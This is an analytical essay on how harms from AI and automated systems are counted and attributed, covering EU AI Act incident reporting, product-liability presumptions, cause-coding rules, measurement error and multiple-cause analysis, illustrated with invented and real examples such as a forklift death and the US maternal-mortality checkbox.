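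The patient's family could claim compensation from the manufacturer, but one missed tumour does not prove a defect. No software or doctor finds every tumour, so if this program misses 5% and specialists miss 10%, it may well be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The claim would be stronger if the program had missed a type of tumour that its documentation listed as detectable, or if its accuracy had dropped after an update.

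Suppose the accuracy did drop after an update. If the family proves that defect, the court can presume that it caused the late diagnosis, because late diagnosis is a typical result of software missing tumours. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing that the doctor had reached the same conclusion before opening the analysis. If it can't, it pays full compensation.

The court would not need to determine why the neural network misread the scan or whether the company's engineers had been careless. It would have to decide what the doctor would have done with a correct analysis only if the manufacturer produced evidence on the point. It could leave the doctor's share of the blame for a later dispute between the manufacturer and the hospital. Many of the questions that took up the Benavides trial would therefore not arise, or would arise only after the family had received compensation.

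### Too many reports and the wrong defendant

One objection to broad reporting is that it will flood regulators with cases that need no action, and the Commission gives this as a reason for covering only serious incidents. Providers also have an incentive to report when in doubt, because failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each report creates work for the authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it.

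The exceptions should limit the number of reports. Besides medical devices, the draft requires only reports about fundamental rights for much of the AI in energy, water, transport and finance, because other EU laws already require companies in those sectors to report incidents. Underreporting may be the greater danger, because the provider decides whether a causal link is reasonably likely and may never hear about the harm. The hospital or bank that uses the system is supposed to tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, but a rejected borrower rarely knows that software was involved, and the bank may not know that the software was wrong.

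The objection to presumptions is more serious, because a presumption can make an innocent manufacturer pay, for example when a doctor would have made the same mistake without the software. The manufacturer's right to recover money from the doctor or hospital is little help if its product was sound, and it has to find evidence for that second claim.

The reply is that a claimant usually can't inspect the system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. The company at least has the logs, the test results and the engineers. This argument is strongest when the company could explain the failure but prefers not to, which is the situation the presumption for undisclosed evidence addresses. It is weaker when the company can't explain the failure either, because the presumption then only determines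 who bears the loss, without bringing out any hidden facts.

Suppose ten families bring similar claims, each with a 60% chance that a defect caused the death. If courts presume causation in all ten, manufacturers will pay for about four deaths that their defects did not cause, whereas if courts require near certainty, about six families who deserve compensation will get none. The presumption seems the better choice here, since a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers. But this argument depends on courts presuming causation only when it is in fact "likely". If they did so at a 20% chance, most of the payments would go to families whose relatives died of something else.

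### The forklift death under EU law

If the death at the bottling plant had happened in the EU with a new vehicle, the manufacturer would probably not have to report it under Article 73. The omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, but these will cover only machines with high-risk AI. The vehicle's lasers and automatic restart may not count as AI, and nothing is known to have malfunctioned.

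The family's claim for compensation would not depend on any of this. EU machinery rules allow an automatic machine to restart on its own only if this does not create a hazardous situation. If the family showed that the forklift broke that rule, the court would presume a defect. It could then also presume the causal link, because a crushing injury is typical of a machine that restarts with someone beneath it. The manufacturer could reply that the restart was safe for anyone who followed the manual. But the court would also have to consider foreseeable use, and workers regularly had to clear torn plastic from the forks.

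The division of fault would matter less than in the United States. If the employer were 50% responsible, the manufacturer 30% and the worker 20%, an American manufacturer would pay 30% or 60% of the loss, depending on the state. Under the directive, the employer's share would not reduce what the manufacturer owes. A court that deducted the worker's 20% would order the manufacturer to pay 80% of the loss, and a court that found the worker's mistake excusable could order it to pay the full amount.

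### Why reports and awards are not counts of AI harm

The two laws cover different events, even when both are fully in force.

| Event | Report under the AI Act? | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit software rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods | Yes, if it happens on a large scale | No, because a lost loan is not covered damage |
| Scan-reading software misses a tumour at its stated error rate | Usually not, because medical device rules apply | Probably not, because there may be no defect |
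| Scan-reading software misses a tumour after a faulty update | Usually not, because medical device rules apply | Yes |
| A home cleaning robot with a faulty sensor ruins a carpet | No, because it is not high-risk | Yes |

A report under the AI Act records a suspicion, and the investigation comes afterwards. The provider was right to report even if the patient's tumour later turns out to have been untreatable from the start. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has similarly said that a report under the separate duty for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing. The maker of an AI-equipped toy or lift may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and the rules for that product, while a single report about a recruitment system could concern thousands of rejected applicants.

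The number of reports will depend heavily on when legal rules take effect, so it can rise even if AI does not become more dangerous. It should jump after December 2027 and again after August 2028, when the law will classify more systems as high-risk. It should then keep rising as companies replace exempt older systems with new ones.

Court awards leave out many harms, because many injured people never sue and many claims end in a settlement. Each award shows that a court held a manufacturer liable, sometimes by presuming that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer is liable for the full amount even if a doctor or an employer contributed more, so the total awarded would overstate the products' share in causing those harms. The Commission will maintain a public database of judgments under the directive, but it will include only final judgments from appeal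 courts and the highest courts, so it will omit cases that a family won at trial and the manufacturer did not appeal.

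## How the choice of rule changes a risk rate

Court awards, mandatory reports and other records of harm from automated systems all measure different things. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What it admits | Several causes? | A human act | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIICS codes | Work injuries | Two at most, a source and a secondary source | Mistakes had no obvious code before 2023 | Weather is a source only as a last resort |
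| Layne's count | Work deaths in which a robot was part of the accident | No cause needed | Makes no difference | Make no difference |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm with an AI system implicated | Yes | Deliberate misuse counts | Appear only in the text |
| CSET's taxonomy | Harm with a direct link to the AI's behaviour | Yes | Does not cancel the link | Do not cancel the link |
| MIT's entity field | Incidents already in the AI Incident Database | No | Labelled "human" | Labelled "other", if at all |
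| NTSB reports | Accidents the agency investigates | Yes, ranked | Can be the probable cause | Can be a contributing factor |
| NHTSA's critical reason | Crashes in a 2005–2007 survey | One, plus associated factors | Nearly always the critical reason | The critical reason in about 2% of crashes |
| NHTSA's 30-second rule | Crashes with automation on shortly beforehand | No cause needed | Makes no difference | Make no difference |
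| Florida product liability | Harm with a defect as a proximate cause | Yes, with percentages of fault | Reduces the compensation a manufacturer owes | Get no percentage |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with a reasonably likely link to a high-risk system | Yes | A later decision need not break the link | No special rule |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product, sometimes with a presumed link | Yes | Only the victim's own fault reduces payment | No special rule |

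### One hundred injuries near robots

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose investigators study 100 injuries near robots and establish which causes were necessary for each one. In 50 cases, both a robot fault and a worker's act, such as reaching into the machine, were necessary. In 20, only a robot fault was necessary, and in 30, only a worker's act. The robots ran for 10 million hours in total.

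| Counting rule | Robots | Workers | Total | Robot injuries per million robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every necessary cause | 70 | 80 | 150 | 7 |
| One label, machines first | 70 | 30 | 100 | 7 |
| Half of each joint case to each side | 45 | 55 | 100 | 4.5 |
| One label, people first | 20 | 80 | 100 | 2 |

The highest rate is three and a half times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the facts of every injury. All the rates are correct, but they measure different things. Eliminating every robot fault would have prevented 70 injuries, and eliminating every mistake by a worker would have prevented 80. The figure of 20 counts only the injuries that training could not have prevented. A safety manager with money for either better sensors or better training needs to compare 70 with 80. If her records attribute an injury to the worker whenever the worker made a mistake, she will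 think that better sensors could have prevented only 20.

The result also depends on what counts as a robot fault. The forklift at the bottling plant seems to have worked as designed. If a fault means a malfunction, the man's death belongs with the 30 injuries that needed only a worker's act. If it includes restarting without checking for people, his death belongs with the 50 that also needed a robot fault. If half of those 50 were like his, the narrower definition would cut the robots' count from 70 to 45, even under the rule that counts every necessary cause.

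### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have a standard explanation for totals such as 150%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions, called component causes, that inevitably produces a disease. If any component is missing, that set no longer produces the disease, much as in the NESS test that lawyers use for merging fires.

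One example uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who neither smoke nor drink, there is 1 case per 100,000 people a year. The rate is 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If the last group had not smoked, its rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If the group had not drunk alcohol, its rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cancers needed both smoking and drinking, and these are counted in both shares.

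A cancer that needed both cigarettes and asbestos belongs in both the smoking share and the occupational share, so the shares for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland use this to correct a mistake in a dispute about cancer. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left for occupational exposures. The 40% may well have been too high, but that argument doesn't show it. People make the same mistake with road crashes if they conclude from the 94% figure for drivers that better vehicles could prevent at most 6%.

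A component cause can also look strong or weak depending on what varies around it. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks (lower legs) if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one turn yellow and concludes that the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, but feeds some birds white corn, concludes that it comes from diet. The same could happen with forklift injuries in two warehouses. In one, every worker skips the emergency stop, but only one of the two forklift models restarts by itself, so injuries will vary with the model and seem to be caused by the machine. In the other, every forklift restarts by itself, but only some workers skip the stop, so the injuries will seem to be caused by the workers. Neither warehouse's records can be used to establish what share of such injuries machines cause in general.

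Overlapping totals appear in published data. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), a news item from an occupational hygiene association, lists 7,327 incidents leading to hospital stays, 2,426 amputations and two eye losses. These outcomes add up to 9,755, which is 8% more than the 9,034 reports, presumably because many people who lost a finger also went to hospital. Causes can overlap in the same way. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a robotics benchmark, allows up to two root causes for each of 4,772 failures, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. None of those failures has the environment as a root cause, which suggests that a classification can leave out the environment even when it allows a second label.

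### False cases and missed cases

So far the example has assumed that investigators found all 100 injuries and nothing else. A real search misses some cases and picks up others that don't belong. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it finds, and its specificity is the share of other events that it correctly leaves out. Together they determine the count:

observed count = sensitivity × true cases + (1 − specificity) × other events

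Suppose there are 100 robot injuries among 10,100 injury reports, and a keyword search finds all 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also picks up 1% of the other 10,000 reports, which is another 100. Half of the 200 cases it finds are then false, even with an error rate of only 1%, because robot injuries are so rare among the reports.

| Situation | True cases | Other events | Observed count | False share |
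|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 50% |
| Robot injuries halve | 50 | 10,000 | 150 | 67% |
| Other reports double | 100 | 20,000 | 300 | 67% |
| The search finds only 61% of true cases | 100 | 10,000 | 161 | 62% |

In the second row, the count falls by only a quarter even though robots have become twice as safe. In the third, the count rises by half because employers filed more reports about other things, although nothing about robots has changed. A total can also be right by accident, as it would be if the search found 61 of 100 true cases and 39 false ones, and so reported 100.

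Reading every keyword match can weed out the wrong ones if the descriptions are good enough. The Ohio reviewers rejected more than half of their matches this way. But reading can't recover cases the search missed, and it takes time that an agency with hundreds of thousands of reports may not have.

### The pregnancy checkbox

The clearest real example comes from US statistics on maternal deaths, where officials added a pregnancy checkbox to death certificates to correct an undercount and produced an overcount. States gradually adopted the new certificate between 2003 and 2017. For every 100,000 live births, the official figures showed 9.9 maternal deaths in 1999 and 20.1 in 2019. *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) describes the resulting headlines announcing that maternal deaths had doubled.

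The checkbox found deaths that the old certificates had missed. But people also ticked it by mistake, and hundreds of women aged 70 or over were recorded as recently pregnant, according to NYU Langone's *Maternal death rates may be overestimated*. The errors led CDC to stop reporting official rates between 2004 and 2017. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* examined 1,691 recorded maternal deaths from 2016 and 2017 and found that the checkbox was the only sign of pregnancy in nearly two-thirds of them.

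Researchers who did not rely on the checkbox found almost no change in the rate, which was 10.2 in 1999–2002 and 10.4 in 2018–2021, according to HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox*. The rate of deaths from direct obstetric causes fell from 7.05 to 5.82. Their rule can miss maternal deaths, because a certificate may not mention pregnancy among the causes. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a review of studies from several countries, estimates that records identify only 61% of maternal deaths (95% interval 37–82%). The only study in the review that measured specificity put it at 98.9%, close to the figure in the robot example. The true US rate may well be above 10, but the checkbox accounted for most of the doubling.

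Version 3 of OIICS added a similar field in 2023, a code for robotic failure. The count under that code will start near zero and should rise as coders learn to use it. The count will rise further if some coders apply the code to any accident near a robot, whether or not robots fail more often.

### Trends that come from the counting

A count can also rise while the risk falls. In another invented example, a company doubles the hours its robots run, but people spend only a little more time near them.

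| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Robot-hours | 10 million | 20 million | +100% |
| Hours people spend near robots | 1 million | 1.2 million | +20% |
| Injuries per million robot-hours | 10 | 7.5 | −25% |
| Injuries per million hours near robots | 100 | 125 | +25% |

The company could truthfully say that its robots had become 25% safer while the union truthfully said that working near them had become 25% more dangerous. The union's denominator is better for judging the risk to a worker, while the company's is better for predicting how many injuries to expect if it buys more of the same robots and uses them in the same way. A denominator must also cover the same population as the count. AIHA notes that, by OSHA's estimate, federal enforcement covers about half of US workers, so dividing the severe injury reports by the whole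 workforce would give about half the true rate.

Changes of definition have a similar effect, and fast-moving technology makes them hard to avoid. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a set of categories from before transformer networks. Revising the categories solves that problem but breaks the comparison with earlier years. An agency can partly restore the comparison by coding one year's cases under both the old and the new rules, which shows how much of the change in the rate comes from the rules. This takes about one extra year's coding, and agencies seldom have the money to recode all the earlier years.

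Press coverage may have the biggest influence on incident databases. In the formula, more coverage means higher sensitivity. Suppose AI systems harm people in 1,000 events a year, and newspapers report 5% of them one year and 10% the next. The database would grow by 50 entries the first year and 100 the second, with no increase in harm. Coverage can also hide a trend. If harmful events doubled to 2,000 but newspapers reported only 2.5% of them, the database would still gain 50 entries. Editors affect the count too. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage people to submit reports, and to the extent that it works, the database's growth is a less reliable measure of harm. Automated monitoring doesn't remove the problem. According to research that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

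Some harms have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. When the faulty parts of the system came into use is unclear, and the harm continued after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. An editor can record one incident or thousands, and can assign them to several different years. Those choices could affect a chart of annual incidents more than all the other incidents in the same year.

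### Several causes on one death certificate

The most common remedy for the single label is to record more causes. According to NCHS's *Documentation of Multiple Cause-of-Death Public Use Tape File for 1981 Data*, US death records have included multiple causes since 1968. But most published figures still use only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events. Similarly, the NTSB's aviation accident records can list several coded findings for one crash and mark each as a cause or a factor.

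*Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* (Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2022) counted the same deaths in three ways. The first used only the underlying cause. The second counted every cause on the death certificate. The third gave half of each death to the underlying cause and divided the other half equally among the contributing causes. The table shows age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people in 2015–2017.

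| Condition | Underlying cause only | Any mention | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 73.3 | 135.8 | 63.5 |
| Diabetes | 18.5 | 64.4 | 24.0 |
| Hypertension | 2.2 | 76.4 | 12.5 |

Death certificates rarely list hypertension as the underlying cause, but they mention it about 35 times as often as they list it that way. Anyone who planned health spending from the first column would overlook it. This is good evidence that recording several causes improves the data. Recording several causes matters less for the leading causes of death, since heart disease, dementia and stroke ranked first, second and third under all three rules. *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data*, which derives its weights from the patterns of causes on certificates, also found little change in the ranking.

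Weights keep the total equal to the number of deaths, but someone has to choose them. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, tested several schemes on all 552,571 deaths in France in 2010. In one, the underlying cause gets a weight *w*, and each of the other causes gets (1 − *w*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of causes on the certificate. They set *w* to 0.5 and admitted that this was subjective, but added that assigning the whole death to the underlying cause (*w* = 1) is subjective too.

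The choice of rule can even determine whether a rate is higher or lower than the official one. When Piffaretti and colleagues weighted every cause equally, the French death rate from diabetes was 25% lower than under the official method. It was 30% higher than under the official method when they ignored complications of the underlying disease and divided half the weight among the separate contributing conditions.

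Another flaw of equal weights, which would be serious for accidents, is that the result depends on how finely the investigator divides the causes. The forklift death has five links: the plastic, the worker's act, the automatic restart, the gap in the sensor field and the employer's procedures. The restart and the sensor gap are both part of the vehicle's design, so equal weights assign the design 40% of the death. If the investigator combines those two links into one entry, the design's share falls to 25%. Like the jury's 33% in Benavides, such a figure does not measure causation.

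The number of causes listed on a death certificate also depends on who writes it. Between 2006 and 2017, the average number on Australian certificates rose from 2.7 to 3.8 for those written by coroners but stayed at 3.3 for those written by doctors. It seems unlikely that only the deaths coroners handle became so much more complicated. If coroners simply began listing more causes, that alone would have raised the "any mention" rates.

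### Analysing the whole system

Some safety researchers think longer lists of causes don't go far enough. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that the chain of events before an accident has no natural beginning, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. If the purpose is to assign blame, the investigator often stops after finding someone to blame. Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the official reports had stopped there, usually with the operators.

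Leveson's main example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot had permission to approach using a radio beacon called Rozo. He typed "R", the beacon's label on his chart, into the flight computer, where "R" meant a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes those events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to another. They include the pilot's failure to check the new course, the mismatch between the chart and the computer, the airline's training, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is enough to explain the error, and choosing only one may reflect a person's own position more than the facts of the crash.

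Leveson proposes treating accidents as failures of control. An analyst maps who or what is supposed to control each part of a system and what information each controller receives, then looks for missing or inadequate controls. At the bottling plant, the vehicle controlled its own restart, but its sensors gave it no information about a man under the forks. The manufacturer tried to control workers' behaviour through a manual, and the employer was supposed to control it through procedures and spot checks. The missed emergency stop is only one item on the resulting list of controls to repair. The method also covers accidents in which every component works as designed.

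The method is difficult to apply consistently. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety professionals analysed the Uber crash in Tempe twice, four weeks apart. They used three methods: STAMP-CAST, based on Leveson's model; AcciMap, which sorts factors by system level and links them; and AcciNet, which attaches factors to tasks. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, so the participants only had to place and classify or connect them.

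| Method | Agreement with the analyst's own earlier choices | Agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP-CAST | 54% | 57% |
| AcciMap | 56% | 42% |
| AcciNet | 55% | 42% |

The researchers had set 80% as the acceptable level, and no method came close. Analysts agreed least about which factors had led to which others. With AcciMap, they typically shared only 27% of those causal links, and someone needs such links to decide whether a machine caused a harm. Different analysts agreed most when using STAMP-CAST, but its shorter list of factors may have made agreement easier (17, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet).

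Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four published analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causes listed in the two that used Leveson's model overlapped by 65%, and those in the two that used AcciMap overlapped by 38%. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' results with an expert analysis and found that none of the three methods it tested was accurate enough.

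These methods are therefore better for finding things to fix than for producing statistics. If two analysts find different weaknesses in the same warehouse, its managers can fix both sets, but comparing totals from analysts at different agencies may show only how the analysts differ. None of these studies measured whether workplaces had fewer accidents after adopting the methods, so the case that they prevent accidents rests on how plausible the fixes are.

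### Separate fields and several results

An easier change would be to replace the single field with three that separately record whether a system was involved, whether its behaviour was necessary to the harm, and whether anyone was at fault.

| Field | What the recorder must establish | Main evidence | Forklift death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | The system was operating and formed part of the event | Machine logs, witnesses | Yes |
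| Necessity | Different behaviour by the system would have prevented the harm | Reconstruction or simulation | Yes, because he would have lived if the vehicle had stayed still |
| Fault | Someone fell short of a named standard | Manuals, safety rules, design records | The worker did by the manual; the manufacturer's and employer's positions are unresolved |

Each field should allow "unknown". A researcher could use the first field for a broad count like NHTSA's, the second for a strict one like CSET's, and the third for questions of responsibility. The AI Incident Database already has separate fields for whether the harm was intentional and whether it was a near miss.

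The agency can often fill in the first field, involvement, from machine logs within minutes, but the second, necessity, may require weeks of reconstruction, and the third, fault, may require a trial. Many records would therefore have the first field filled in and the other two marked unknown. For chatbots, the second field depends on stored conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues note that keeping user data for this purpose raises privacy concerns. The extra fields are probably worth having only if the agency also pays people to fill them in for at least a random sample of cases. It could then use the sample to estimate how many of the remaining cases a strict rule would exclude.

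Agencies can also publish results under more than one rule. CDC's *Maternal Mortality* page lets readers recalculate the maternal death rate assuming that between 0.25% and 1% of death certificates have a wrongly ticked checkbox, or using their own values for missed and false cases. The IIHS study of Waymo similarly showed, on a smaller scale, how the doubtful crashes changed its results. Companies may quote only the most favourable figure and campaigners only the worst. An agency can reduce that risk by choosing its main rule before it sees the results and presenting the others as checks.

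Reporting combinations of causes avoids some of these choices. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* analysed 303 accident reports for patterns among the robot's characteristics, the errors and the physical surroundings, and found seven recurring types. One is "unexpected activation", which would fit the forklift death without anyone having to decide whether the man or the machine caused it. In the invented example, the investigators could publish the three original groups: 50 injuries that needed both a robot fault and a worker's act, 20 that needed only the fault and 30 that needed only the act. Readers could then use these counts to calculate every rate in the table. A rate of 2 per million on its own would not give them enough information to work out the counts.
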